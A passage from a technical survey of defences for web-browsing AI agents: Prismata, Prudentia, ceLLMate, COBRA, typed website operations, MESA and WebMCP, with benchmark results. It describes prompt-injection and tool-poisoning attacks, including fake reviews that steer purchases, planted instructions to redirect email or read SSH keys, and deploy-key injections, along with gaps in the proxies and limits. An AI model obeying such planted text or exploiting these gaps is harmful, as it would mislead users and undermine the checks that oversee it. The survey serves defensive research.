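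The system also queries each untrusted element separately, so an instruction in one review cannot change how the model reads another. This protects averages over many reviews. It does not help if the user wants to avoid any product with a reported defect, because a single false complaint is then enough to rule a product out.

### Prismata

Prismata sorts content by origin into four groups: the site's developer, ordinary users, hosted parties such as marketplace sellers, and external suppliers such as advertisers. It needs no markings from the site owner. Instead, a model works down the DOM tree and labels each element before reading its contents. If a container has the heading "Reviews", everything in it gets the users' label, and the model never reads the reviews. No element can be more trusted than the one that contains it. The scheme adapts the Biba model, a 1977 set of rules for protecting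 data integrity.

A second check covers buttons, links and form fields. For each one, a model sees only the user's task and the chain of elements leading down to it from the top of the tree, then decides whether the task requires that control. A fake review elsewhere on the page is not in the chain, so it cannot affect the decision. Ordinary code then removes content the task does not need, makes the remaining third-party content read-only, and rejects any action on a forbidden control.

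This fails if an attacker's text lies in the chain itself and no heading or other cue comes before it. Villa and colleagues examined 5,664 saved pages with 90,408 instances of untrusted content to see how common this is. Only 1,086 instances (1.2%) contained something that an agent could click or fill in, and 94 of those had no earlier cue. All but 15 of the 94 were ordinary links, and following a link should not change anything on a well-built site. Language models annotated the pages, so these counts depend on the models' accuracy.

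Villa and colleagues tested Prismata with three kinds of malicious pop-up on copies of websites from WebArena. They counted an attack as successful if the agent interacted with the planted content. Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 26.6% of tasks with Prismata and 29.9% without it. On WASP, only one of 42 attacks succeeded even without Prismata, so Prismata had little room to improve the result.

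Prismata can remove pop-ups because almost no task needs them. Reviews are harder to handle because some purchases depend on them. In those cases, Prismata shows the review text to the planner as read-only content. The planner cannot click anything inside a review, but an injection there could still influence which of the task's allowed actions the planner chooses. Villa and colleagues' threat model excludes fake reviews that steer a purchase, which they regard as a moderation problem for the site.

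### When almost everything is untrusted

Most of what an agent reads on the web would be untrusted even if every region had the right label and the interpreter followed both rules fully. Sellers write listings, users write forum posts, and customers write reviews. The branch rule extends the untrusted label to every action that depends on this content. A policy that requires trusted data will then block many ordinary tasks, and one that requires user approval instead will interrupt so often that users start approving out of habit.

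Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that this objection starts from the wrong comparison. Researchers usually compare a labelled agent that gets no human help with an undefended agent that can take any action. But products such as GitHub Copilot already ask for approval before most consequential actions. A labelled agent can skip the request whenever an action satisfies the policy, so labels may reduce interruptions.

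To measure this, Kolluri and colleagues count the approvals an agent needs on the tasks it completes. They also calculate a completion rate for each limit *k* on the number of approvals per task:

TCR@*k* = (tasks completed with at most *k* approvals) ÷ (all tasks).

TCR@0 is therefore the share of tasks that the agent completes without any approval.

They then built Prudentia, a version of Fides whose planner receives the labels and policies and tries to avoid violating the policies. Before revealing a hidden value, the planner must state why the value is needed and list its planned next actions. It can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of data, which relabels the data as trusted. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals.

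The AgentDojo results with o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, were:

| Agent | Total approvals | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agent that asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Simple agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| Fides | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

The totals are averages over five runs. Prudentia's total follows from its reported 2.9-fold reduction relative to the first agent. With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and Fides 36.8, but Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

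On WASP, Prudentia needed no approvals with any of four models, and no attack diverted it. The simple agent needed between 1.0 and 3.65 approvals per task, and attacks diverted it in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases. But Kolluri and colleagues note that WASP's user tasks are so simple that the agent never has to read untrusted content to decide what to do next. The result shows that labels need not interrupt the user when strangers' text on the page is irrelevant to the task, but it doesn't answer the objection for tasks that depend on that text.

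The AgentDojo figures are better evidence because some of those tasks depend on untrusted data. On these, Prudentia reduced approvals by a factor of up to 2.5 compared with Fides, but the tests involved no real users. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals an agent would have needed in runs without an attack and assumed that the user would grant them all. Six of the paper's eight authors also worked on Fides.

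For the headphone task, Prudentia would have to ask the user at least once, because the purchase depends on reviews. It could ask the user to endorse A's reviews, but one of them complains of a broken earcup, and the user has no way to check that complaint. It could instead ask for approval to buy B, which would look like a reasonable pair of headphones within the budget. To notice the attack, the user would need to know that a single review had ruled out A. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of such requests to future work, but suggest that provenance labels could supply this kind of information.

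## Limits attached to each branch and enforced on outgoing requests

A policy based on provenance labels treats honest and fake reviews alike, because strangers wrote both. Another kind of defence limits the agent's actions, for example by capping its spending, and accepts values from any source if the resulting action stays within the limits. On the web, it is hard to find something to apply the limits to.

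### Why a request is easier to judge than a click

A click is only a pair of screen coordinates. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that lets an agent click only at (246, 1023), which is useless because what a click does depends on the page. Rules about navigation are also easy to get around. When the researchers blocked an agent from opening Hacker News directly, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

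When a click changes something on a website, the browser normally has to send an HTTP request, a message to the site's server. A request has a method (usually GET to read data and POST to submit it), an address and often some named fields. The request's effect does not depend on how the page looks. A POST request to GitLab's address for SSH keys adds a login key to the user's account, even if the agent sent it by clicking a button labelled "Accept cookies".

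ceLLMate is a browser extension that intercepts these requests. It needs a site description, which Meng and colleagues call an agent sitemap, to translate requests into named operations. The site's developers or another trusted party write the description, along with a library of rules for the operations. Part of the example for Amazon looks like this:

| Request | Operation | Rule |
|---|---|---|
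| GET, cart page | View the cart | Allow |
| POST, cart page | Change the cart | Allow |
| POST, order page | Place the order | Allow if the total is within a set maximum |

Before the run, a model reads the user's request, picks the smallest set of rules the task needs and fills in values such as the maximum. It sees no web content. Once the user confirms the rules, they stay in force for the whole session, and the extension blocks requests to unrelated sites. The extension can also count requests, because a limit of $50 per order would otherwise permit two orders of $49.

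Meng and colleagues considered WASP's injections too weak to test this properly, so they wrote 12 scripts that carry out the benchmark's attacker goals on GitLab directly, as if an attacker had taken complete control of the agent. With rules that allowed only reading and writing issues, ceLLMate blocked all 12, including scripts that deleted projects or added SSH keys. However, every script attempted a forbidden operation, and ceLLMate would let through any comment on an issue, whatever it said. ceLLMate also made page navigation 7% to 15% slower.

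ceLLMate works with any browser agent, including reactive ones, so it has no plan to consult and cannot tell what stage a task has reached. In the headphone task, permission to place an order would be active while the agent was still reading reviews. Suppose an altered image in a listing makes the quarantined model return the position of the "Buy now" button when the plan is looking for the reviews tab. If the item costs less than $200, ceLLMate lets the order through.

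### How COBRA attaches limits to a plan

Zingrillo and colleagues designed COBRA to close this gap by giving each branch of a fixed plan its own limits. Its web side uses a modified version of ceLLMate's request filter, and Ilia Shumailov belongs to both research groups.

The planner starts from the user's request and user-approved descriptions of websites and tools. COBRA stores a cryptographic hash of each approved description so it can detect changes. If a description changes, even only in its explanatory text, COBRA stops using it until the user approves the new version.

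While writing the plan, the planner lists the security-critical values the task requires. If the user has neither supplied a value nor authorised a source for it, COBRA prompts the user before the run begins. For example, if the user requests a payment to the plumber without giving the account number or saying where to find it, COBRA prompts the user about the number. COBRA shows no such prompts during the run, so page content cannot trigger one.

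Ordinary code then parses the finished program. It lists the branches, the variable that each condition depends on and any destinations that the program names. Parsing can't show which requests the user would want in each branch, so COBRA calls the planner model again, still without any page content. The model annotates each branch with the permitted destinations, operations and values. It might annotate the headphone program like this:

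| Part of the program | Permitted operations | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Whole program | Search, read reviews | Only on the shop's site |
| Inside the `if` on line 6 | Place an order | For `item` only, with a total below $200 |

Each time the interpreter chooses a branch, a component called the Branch Resolution Hub activates that branch's limits and adds them to those of the enclosing branches. An order from inside the `if` must therefore go to the shop's site and cost less than $200. When the program leaves the branch, the hub restores the earlier limits, and orders are no longer permitted. The misdirected click on "Buy now" would fail under COBRA because the program has not yet entered the branch that permits an order.

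Some limits contain variables, such as `item`, that the hub fills in during the run. In Zingrillo and colleagues' example, if the hub permits a request with $40 in its price field, COBRA blocks a request with $80 there. This catches a request that differs from the one the plan produced. It would not help if the $40 were itself a false value read from the page, because the limit would contain the same false value. To address this, COBRA separately requires security-critical values to come from the user or from a source the plan authorises. The planner decides which values are critical.

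Finally, two proxies, programs that sit between the agent and the network, check everything the agent sends. One checks web requests, and the other checks calls to tools offered through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets services provide named tools to AI agents. Both enforce the same active limits, so an attacker cannot avoid a limit on a website by getting the agent to use an equivalent tool.

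If the user has approved a site description, the web proxy compares the request's method, address and fields with the limits. Otherwise, it checks only the destination against a list of permitted sites. Zingrillo and colleagues call this host-level enforcement. The list contains the sites that the user's request designates as trusted and a standing set of common infrastructure and analytics services that pages need in order to load. A request that carried private data to one of those services would pass this check.

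### A $200 limit on the headphone order

The limit is useful against item C, the $2,000 pair. If C's seller gets it past the budget filter with a false price of $199, the proxy still finds a total of $2,000 in the order request and blocks it, regardless of how the seller deceived the model.

The limit does not block the order for B that results from the fake defect report on item A, because that order goes to the right site, is for the item the program selected and costs $150.

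| Page content | Order request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reviews and descriptions | A, total $180 | Allowed |
| C's description gives a price of $199 | C, total $2,000 | Blocked |
| Fake report that A is defective | B, total $150 | Allowed |

A tighter limit would not solve this. The planner writes the limits before it has information about what the shop sells, so it can't write one that permits A and excludes B. Such a limit would also block the correct purchase if A really were defective.

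Even the protection against C depends on the shop including a total in its order request. Amazon's order request has no total, so ceLLMate's description of Amazon specifies the page element where the total appears. The extension reads that element and stores the latest value, because the browser discards the checkout page before sending the order. The extension also delays the agent between actions that change something, so the agent can't change a quantity and check out before the total updates. Sellers can't write to this element, but someone must update the description when Amazon changes its page layout.

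COBRA has no equivalent check. Zingrillo and colleagues say COBRA would have to read the price from the screen, where the shop's total may be hard to tell apart from a similar-looking figure in an advertisement or review. Since COBRA's web proxy is based on ceLLMate's, it could perhaps use named page elements too, at least for sites with approved descriptions.

### What COBRA promises and what it enforces

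The purchase of B also shows the gap between Zingrillo and colleagues' definition of data-flow integrity and the looser rule that COBRA enforces. Let *P* be the plan, and let *d* and *d*′ be two versions of the pages that differ only in what strangers wrote. For branches, the definition requires

Path(*P*, *d*) = Path(*P*, *d*′).

COBRA enforces a different condition. Let *R*(*b*) be the set of requests that satisfy the limits of branch *b* and of every branch around it. Each request *r* that the agent sends from *b* must satisfy

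*r* ∈ *R*(*b*).

The fake review violates the definition because it changes the path, even though both possible orders satisfy the enforced condition. Zingrillo and colleagues describe this condition accurately when they explain the mechanism, but their claim that COBRA eliminates branch steering is true only of steering that leads to a request outside the plan's limits.

The enforced condition is probably the better goal for a web agent, since a program that ignored all reviews could not do what the user asked. Its value depends on the worst request that each reachable branch permits. In the headphones example, the user ends up with a slightly worse pair. But if a bank's plan approves a loan when the applicant's documents show enough income, the approval branch has to permit a request such as `POST /loans/{id}/approve`. A forged payslip leads the plan into that branch, the request is within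 the branch's limits, and the bank could lose the entire loan.

Other defences of this type have the same weakness. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits the calls an agent can make to named tools, but explicitly excludes attacks that get an agent to favour the attacker's product among valid options. Meng and colleagues say ceLLMate neutralises branch steering, but acknowledge that it cannot prevent misuse of permitted actions. It stops a disguised button from sending a forbidden request, but it would not stop the order for B.

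### Switching off one part at a time

STEER-Bench, the benchmark on which the undefended fixed-plan agent failed 89.5% of the time, also measures what each part of COBRA contributes. Zingrillo and colleagues ran all 199 attack cells, where a cell is one task in one configuration, against the complete system and against a version with the relevant part switched off. The complete system blocked every attack. Without the relevant part, the success rates were:

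| Part switched off | Attack cells | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the fields of a request | 26 | 100% |
| Limits on sites and addresses | 24 | 100% |
| Proxy for tool calls | 15 | 67% |
| Limits shared by web requests and tool calls | 72 | 100% |
| Rule that critical values need a trusted source | 33 | 55% |
| Detection of changed descriptions | 5 | 80% |
| Separation of the plan from page content | 9 | 67% |
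| Expiry of limits when a branch ends | 10 | 100% |
| Combination of limits in nested branches | 5 | 80% |
| All | 199 | 87.6% |

Where the rate is below 100%, another part of COBRA still blocked some of the attacks. The percentages correspond to 174 successes in total, or 87.4%. The published 87.6% probably comes from averaging rounded figures.

These results are good evidence that each part stops attacks the rest of the system would miss, but they show less about whether the limits are right. An order for B could never count as a successful attack, because it breaks no limit. If the benchmark scores actions against limits that COBRA itself generated, a harmful action would also count as permitted when a limit was too loose. This is less of a concern because each test specifies its intended violation in advance, but the benchmark cannot show the harm from omitting a limit that nobody thought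 of.

COBRA also blocked legitimate actions in four of 138 benign cells (those without an attack), or 2.9%. Three were in the suite on expiring limits and one was in the suite on nested branches, where individually reasonable limits became too strict in combination. These two suites have only 15 attack cells between them, and presumably at most 15 benign cells, since several attacks can share one benign cell. Their combined false-block rate would then be 27% or more. The counts are small, but false blocks could matter because plans for browser tasks contain dozens of branches.

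### Tests on four other benchmarks

Zingrillo and colleagues also ran 1,312 attacks from four benchmarks that other researchers had built. They report that COBRA blocked all 1,259 within its threat model. Their results for the individual benchmarks account for the difference:

| Benchmark | Attacks | In scope | Reason for leaving out the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm | 51 | 21 | 30 use channels that the web proxy cannot inspect, such as email protocols |
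| WASP | 21 | 19 | 2 depend on the meaning of free text |
| MCPTox | 1,223 | 1,210 | 13 have hidden effects on the tool provider's server |
| MCPSecBench | 17 | 9 | 8 target network connections, command names or software bugs |
| Total | 1,312 | 1,259 | 53 left out |

The 30 attacks from OS-Harm did not succeed either, because they require actions not in the fixed plan. The remaining 23 attacks are outside COBRA's stated scope. About 96% of the attacks in scope come from MCPTox, which involves tool calls and no browsing. Only 40 attacks, from OS-Harm and WASP, test the filter for web requests.

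Zingrillo and colleagues tested the proxy on the 21 web attacks from OS-Harm, replacing the fixed-plan agent with a reactive one told to obey any instructions on the screen. All 21 attacks succeeded without the proxy and none succeeded with it, while the corresponding legitimate operations still worked. No approved site descriptions were available, so the proxy checked only which sites the agent contacted.

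Of the 19 WASP attacks in scope, five contact another site and 14 misuse the site where the user's task takes place. Checking only the destination stopped the five, but all 14 same-site attacks succeeded. When the proxy used descriptions of GitLab and Reddit from the ceLLMate project, all 19 failed and the agent still completed every benign task. In one case, the user asked for a comment on a GitLab issue, and the injection tried to make the agent create a deploy key, which gives access to a project's code. Both requests go to GitLab, but only the comment matches an operation the plan permits.

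The two remaining WASP attacks use the operation the user asked for and change only the text. An insulting comment and a friendly one go to the same address in the same field, so no rule about requests can block one and allow the other.

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studies tool poisoning, where an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. The attack can work even if the agent never uses the poisoned tool. In one example, the attacker writes in the description that every email must go through a certain address for "secure routing", and the agent changes the recipient when it uses the ordinary email tool. Other descriptions contain instructions to read a private SSH key before creating a file. Across 20 model configurations from 2025 and earlier, attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, with a maximum of 72.8%, and the models almost never refused.

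COBRA blocked all 1,210 cases in which the attack changed the tool or its parameters. Without enforcement, all of these attacks succeeded. Since far fewer attacks succeeded against Wang, Gao and colleagues' agents, this test seems to measure what gets past the proxy if an agent has already been deceived. In the other 13 cases, the malicious call is identical to the legitimate one, and the harm happens on a server the proxy cannot inspect. COBRA completed 79% of tasks under attack, compared with 100% without enforcement, mainly because the planner failed to write a suitable plan. The MCPTox paper reports 1,348 cases, and Zingrillo and colleagues do not explain why they used 1,223.

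A poisoned description is most dangerous if the user approves it, because the planner then reads it as trusted input. The hash shows only that the text has not changed since approval. Meng and colleagues' description of just part of GitLab has 51 entries, so careful review would be a lot of work for an ordinary user.

*MCPSecBench* (2025) covers a broader range of attacks on the tool protocol. COBRA blocked all nine that were in scope. Five of them involve a server that impersonates an approved tool or a tool whose definition changes after approval, and COBRA blocked these by checking the server's identity and the hash of the tool's definition. It blocked the other four because their parameters broke the active limits. The benchmark also includes deliberately vulnerable client software and attacks that intercept network traffic, which are out of scope because limits on an agent's actions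 cannot address them.

### When a model writes the limits

The proxies apply their rules exactly, but a language model writes the rules. If the planner omits the $200 limit, the proxy will allow a $2,000 order. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this point about an earlier version of Progent, whose guarantees depend on its policies being correct and complete.

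Progent gives some idea of how often such limits fail. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o write limits for each AgentDojo task from the user's request and the list of tools, which reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5%. Letting the model revise the limits during the run, with every revision accepted, reduced it to 1.0%, and having a person review the limits reduced it to zero. On ASB, another benchmark for agents with named tools, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9% with model-written limits and to zero with hand-written ones. In most of the remaining attacks, the model had permitted a tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a tool the task needed.

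Choosing from ready-made rules should be easier than writing new ones. Meng and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 209 tasks for shopping, travel and software development sites. Each model chose exactly the right rules at least 94% of the time in every category. On the 32 shopping tasks that also required a value, such as a maximum price, the models got both the rules and the values right in 27, 26 and 31, respectively. When asked to add a sofa under $300 to a wishlist, one model chose a rule for adding items to the shopping cart, apparently because that rule had a price limit.

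COBRA's planner has the harder job of writing limits for every branch. Zingrillo and colleagues included this step in their tests but did not publish a separate error rate for it. Foerster and colleagues had earlier decided against adding data policies to their agent, partly because a model would have to write them and might get them wrong.

### What the attacker is assumed to know

COBRA's threat model follows Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. The current plan is somewhat like the key, because the attacker cannot see it or adapt to it. But a plan is easier to guess than a random key, because it follows from the user's request and tends to use familiar routines, such as the one that Foerster and colleagues' false cookie notice exploited.

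The proxy blocks requests outside the limits even if the attacker has read the whole program, so keeping the plan secret matters only for attacks that stay within the limits. An attacker who could predict the plan would look for the branch with the loosest limits and work out what a page has to show to trigger it. COBRA's threat model excludes such an attacker, so none of its tests includes one. The fake review of item A requires even less knowledge of the plan, since its author only has to guess that some shoppers' agents avoid products with reported defects.

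### Whether the defence has to be probabilistic

Foerster and colleagues expected data-flow defences to be probabilistic largely because a click has no fixed meaning. COBRA avoids this problem on the web by applying exact rules to requests. The proxy can compare $2,000 with a limit of $200 without relying on a model's judgement, and an attacker cannot change the result by redesigning the page.

Foerster and colleagues had already called ceLLMate's request-level rules a natural fit for browser agents, so this is less of a reversal than it may seem. Their doubts were about agents that operate a whole computer, where programs can write directly to files or send email without making a web request. COBRA does not resolve those doubts because its proxies cannot inspect such actions, which Zingrillo and colleagues list as an open problem. Even in the browser, some sites send updates through WebSockets,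 continuous connections whose messages are often in private formats. Meng and colleagues leave these to future work.

Using a model to write the limits reintroduces some chance of error. COBRA's planner writes them before it has seen any page, so an attacker may benefit from a loose limit but cannot use page content to create one. With a model that checks screenshots, by contrast, an attacker can keep adjusting an image until the model accepts it. A person can also inspect COBRA's limits before the run begins.

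Foerster and colleagues' conclusion still applies to choices that the limits leave open. Whether a defect report is true or a comment is insulting depends on meaning, so checking for either would again require fallible judgement. The exact checks also require a description of each site's operations, which few websites publish.

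## Replacing clicks with typed website operations

So far, the headphone program has called `search`, `get_reviews` and `buy` as if every shop offered them. If a trusted developer supplies such functions, the planner can write the plan as calls to them instead of clicks. Each function is a typed operation, with a name, declared input and output types, and effects that the planner can look up before the run.

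### From a screen position to a named operation

An agent with only a browser would have to replace line 7 of the program with something like this:

```
7a  spot = find("button that buys this item")   # quarantined model: coordinates
7b  click(spot)                                 # ACTION; parameter: spot
```

The planner described the right button, but the interpreter receives only a pair of coordinates. As with the false cookie notice, an advertisement that imitates the button can redirect the planned click to itself, and the click may then send a request that the plan did not include.

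`buy(item)` removes this vulnerability. Its code contains the address and fields of the request that places an order, so no model has to find a button, and a fake button has no effect.

Piet and colleagues require trusted code to fix each function's target and effects, and they reject generic wrappers around clicks. For example, a function called `press` that takes a description and has a model find the matching element on the page would give an attacker the same opening as a click. They expect such functions to be easier to write for websites than for desktop programs, because many visitor actions already reach the site's server as requests that a developer can turn into functions.

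### What strangers can still influence

An operation with a fixed effect can still return an attacker's text. For example, `get_reviews` works correctly when it returns a review containing an injection. A reactive agent that reads the review might then call `add_to_cart`, even if the user only asked for a summary. Piet and colleagues warn that comments on a software project could lead an agent to call `delete_repo`. In both cases, every call would have the right types, and the site would carry it out as documented.

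Typed operations are not a reliable defence against control-flow hijacking unless the plan is also fixed. In the WASP tests, Baya's interface protected some reactive agents but made others easier to divert. Chow and colleagues attribute the improvements to operations returning narrower data than a whole web page.

Attackers may also be able to corrupt an operation's arguments. In `buy(item)`, for example, the item comes from the shop's data and depends on the reviews. But when one of Baya's programs updates the user's forum biography, no page can change the username or the new text, because the planner wrote both into the program.

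### The contract for a product search

For a planner that cannot see the site, a list of function names is too little to go on. Chow and colleagues give every operation in Baya's interface a contract with four parts, which they illustrate with a product search:

| Part | Content | Contract for `search_products` |
|---|---|---|
| Types | What the operation takes and returns | Takes a text query and returns a list of product records |
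| Preconditions | What must be true before the call | The query is not empty, and the agent has a valid login if the catalogue needs one |
| Effects | What a successful call returns and changes | Returns matches in order of relevance and changes nothing on the site |
| Errors | How the call can fail | Raises an authentication error if the site refuses the login |

If nothing matches, the operation returns an empty list, so the program can distinguish an unsuccessful search from a failed login. Each product record gives the stock code, name, price, rating and web address, and whether the product is in stock. The price must be a number, but the rating may be missing, so the planner can specify in advance where to rank headphones without one.

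Preconditions matter most when one operation depends on another. The test shop's documentation lists size and colour as optional when adding a product to the cart, but the live site rejects clothing without them. Valid sizes differ between products, so the contract has to require the program to look them up first.

The effects part separates operations that only read data from those that change something. A program can safely repeat `search_products` after a failure, but repeating `buy` could place a second order. The distinction also helps anyone auditing a plan find the lines that could do harm.

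The file that describes GitLab's operations is about 1.8 MB, so Baya's planner first searches a compact catalogue and then reads only the contracts for operations it might use.

### One contract, two implementations

Chow and colleagues sketch two ways to implement the product search. The first converts the search into the filter notation that the shop's native API expects, sends a GET request, and copies the values in the response into product records. In this notation, filters with the same group number combine with OR, and filters with different numbers combine with AND, so one wrong digit could turn "noise-cancelling and under $200" into "noise-cancelling or under $200".

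The second uses Playwright, a tool for controlling a browser from a script. The function opens the shop's search page in a browser with no visible window, finds each product with selectors, and converts the displayed price into a number. The page may contain text written by strangers, but ordinary code extracts the fields and no model reads the rest.

The planner writes the same program in either case and tests it on invented product records. But the two sketches are less interchangeable than Chow and colleagues suggest. The contract takes a text query, while the sketch of the native version takes a minimum and maximum price. Their results could also differ, because the shop's native search needs the exact product title and its search page accepts loose descriptions. Someone has to test each implementation, since two implementations with the same types can still behave differently.

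In the browser version, whether the seller can fake the price also depends on the selector. If the code read the first dollar amount in a product's box, C's seller could put "$199" in the product name and get past the budget filter. The selector has to point to the element where the shop itself displays the price.

### Typed fields in the headphone program

With these operations, the program becomes:

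```
1  found = search_products("noise-cancelling headphones")  # ACTION; returns typed records
2  cheap = [p for p in found if p.price < 200]             # BRANCH: price is a number
3  for p in by_rating(cheap):                              # rating is a number or missing
4      reviews = get_reviews(p.sku)                        # ACTION; returns customers' text
5      defects = quarantined("Do these reviews report defects?", reviews)
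6      if defects == "no":                                 # BRANCH: still depends on a model
7          buy(p.sku)                                      # ACTION; parameter: stock code
8          break
```

Lines 1 to 3 don't need a model, so a false price in C's description has no effect. The rating is also a plain number, so the wording of a review cannot change how the program reads it, though fake five-star scores can still raise the rating.

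Line 5 is different because the reviews are free text. Chow and colleagues discuss a similar request, to find reviewers who mention that a product's ear cups are too small. A search for "small" would miss customers who describe the problem in other words. Chow and colleagues instruct the planner to narrow the candidates with ordinary code and call a model only for the judgement that remains. In the headphone program, the model never sees reviews of anything that costs $200 or more.

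The planner could avoid the model by searching the reviews for words like "broken" and "defect". No injection could then work on line 5, but branch steering would become easier. A rival could rule out A just by posting a review of it containing the word "broken", and an honest customer who wrote "not a single defect" would also rule it out.

The 11 of Baya's 627 programs that called a model at run time used it to classify subjective reviews, match descriptions by meaning or summarise text. The counts for each site below follow from published percentages:

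| Site | Programs | Contain a model call | Called a model at run time | Use approximate text matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 187 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Shop | 171 | 8 | 7 | 25 |
| Shop administration | 154 | 2 | 1 | 43 |
| Forum | 115 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 627 | 13 | 11 | 105 |

In two programs, the model call never ran because it was a fallback and ordinary code succeeded first. The approximate matcher compares strings by similarity and does not use a model.

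These figures are lower than an earlier estimate by Piet and colleagues, who assessed WebArena's tasks by hand and judged that about 16% of those on the same four sites would need a model at run time. The two sets of tasks are not identical, and Baya's planner has instructions to prefer ordinary code. Typed fields probably account for much of the difference, but some programs may be matching words where the task calls for judgement.

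### Where real sites fall short

Few sites offer a complete set of operations. The test forum, Postmill, has 16 native operations, which support only 33% of its 129 tasks. None of them lets a visitor vote on a post or reply to it, though the web pages allow both. GitLab has far more operations, but users can generate an RSS token (a key for subscribing to private updates) only through the web pages. The shop's reports on popular search terms and best-selling products are also available only on its administration pages.

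Chow and colleagues filled these gaps by writing Playwright functions by hand. These functions can break when the site changes its layout, so someone has to maintain them. A fixed-plan agent cannot work around a missing operation during the run. Baya's planner can correct how a program uses an operation but cannot add a new operation.

Developers also have to decide how much each operation should do. Piet and colleagues point out that functions for single clicks and page changes can cover many of a site's features, but the planner then has to reconstruct the workflow and guess the state of each page. A single function for the whole checkout is easier to use, but it might silently choose the delivery method or payment card. `buy(item)` has this problem. A safer version would require the delivery address, payment method and maximum total as inputs.

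### Poisoning the interface while building it

Writing these functions by hand is slow. A model could instead explore the live site and write them, but Piet and colleagues warn that a planted review could cause it to write a data leak into `get_reviews`, which would affect every later plan that calls the function. An attacker could also target the documentation, for example with a false note that `buy` works only after a call to some other operation.

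Piet and colleagues propose three safeguards:

- Developers build the functions from material that strangers cannot write to. This could be the code of the site's own pages, or a recording of the requests that a seeded test account sends. A seeded account contains only data that the developers put there.
- A program checks each function's code against its declared effects. If the contract for `get_reviews` allows only reading, any request that changes something fails the check.
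- A person reviews each function before it enters the trusted interface.

Chow and colleagues suggest a separate onboarding phase for each site. The exploring agent would use an account with as few permissions as possible, and developers would test the finished functions for unexpected changes to the site. The functions would be allowed to contact only approved addresses.

These are still proposals. The automatic check could catch a `get_reviews` that sends data to a stranger's server, but it would miss one that leaves out complaints about one seller, because that version makes no forbidden request. Comparing the function's output with the known reviews on a test site might reveal the omission if the test included that seller.

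### Drafting site descriptions automatically

Zingrillo and colleagues built a tool called MESA to draft the site descriptions that COBRA uses to check requests. MESA opens a site in a browser, using a logged-in session if necessary, then follows its links and records the pages, forms and fields it finds. A model then proposes a list of operations, such as searching or creating a post, and the site's owner can edit the list. For each remaining operation, MESA writes the request and a tool definition. Ordinary code removes duplicates and checks that each request agrees with its tool definition.

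Even without human editing, the drafts often contained every operation a task needed. They did so for 18 of 25 website tasks (72%) from OSWorld-MCP, a version of OSWorld in which agents can also call tools, and for 18 of 26 forum tasks (69%) from WebArena. For the other forum tasks, the drafts were partly complete in three cases and insufficient in five. MESA covered a larger share of its forum tasks than Postmill's native interface does of the full set, probably because MESA describes the requests behind the forms that visitors use. The comparison is rough because the 26 tasks are only a subset.

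Missing details also weaken COBRA's protection. If the description of an order leaves out the field for the total, COBRA cannot attach the $200 limit to that field.

MESA reads live pages, so an injection could reach it too. Its prompts mark page content as data, which makes injections less effective but does not rule them out. Zingrillo and colleagues do not treat the drafts as trusted. The site's owner must review and publish a description, and each COBRA user must then approve it. The tests measured how many of the necessary operations the drafts contained. They did not include an attacker, so they do not show how reliably these reviews would catch a planted entry.

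### Operations that sites publish themselves

A site's owner knows its operations better than any crawler does, and in 2026 browser makers began testing WebMCP, which lets owners publish those operations. A web page can use it to register JavaScript functions as tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema that defines its inputs. Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP* recommends this as more reliable than simulated clicks, because the site declares what a control is for and the agent does not have to infer it.

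*WebMCP*, the draft specification from the W3C Web Machine Learning Community Group, is not a web standard or on the formal track to become one, but companies have started using it. According to Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*, Chrome opened a trial for websites in June 2026. In August, Shopify announced ten tools on every shop that uses its Liquid templates, and OpenAI added support to the browser in ChatGPT's desktop app. An unofficial guide, also titled *WebMCP*, lists a trial in Microsoft Edge as well, while the positions of Firefox and Safari were still under discussion in early November.

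WebMCP does not fit well with fixed plans. A page registers its tools when it loads, and they disappear when the user closes the page, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Adds WebMCP Site Tools To ChatGPT’s Browser*. A planner that has to finish before the agent opens the site cannot see them. Fetching the list from the live page would mean reading text from that page before writing the plan. A developer could instead save the tool definitions in advance and have the user approve them, as COBRA does with site descriptions. The agent could then check during the run that the definitions had not changed.

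A WebMCP definition also guarantees less than one of Baya's contracts. The guide's example, a tool that adds an entry to a to-do list, declares its inputs but no preconditions, effects or possible errors. A site can label a tool as read-only, but the label is only a hint. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that third-party scripts on a page, such as advertising code, can replace the site's tools or misdescribe their own. They tested agents that choose tools during the run, but a fixed plan that calls a tool by name also depends on that name referring to the right function. Saving the definitions would not solve this problem, because a definition does not include the function's code. Lee and colleagues recommend tying each tool's identity to the source that registered it and keeping a log of registrations.

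Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP* demonstration promotes tool calls as more secure than having agents read the page, which it describes as vulnerable to prompt injection. With tools, an agent doesn't need to find a button on the screen, but a tool that returns reviews still returns whatever the reviewers wrote, including any injected instructions. OpenAI runs a safety review on each tool call, though Search Engine Journal notes that this does not guarantee that a site or its responses are trustworthy.

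It is uncertain how many sites will publish operations that suit fixed plans. Zingrillo and colleagues point out that some owners earn advertising revenue from human visitors, and others may not want agents to use their services at all. Owners who publish operations can decide where an agent has to stop. Shopify's `proceed_to_checkout`, for example, takes the shopper to the checkout page with the current cart but does not complete the purchase.

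## Which tasks fixed plans complete, and at what cost

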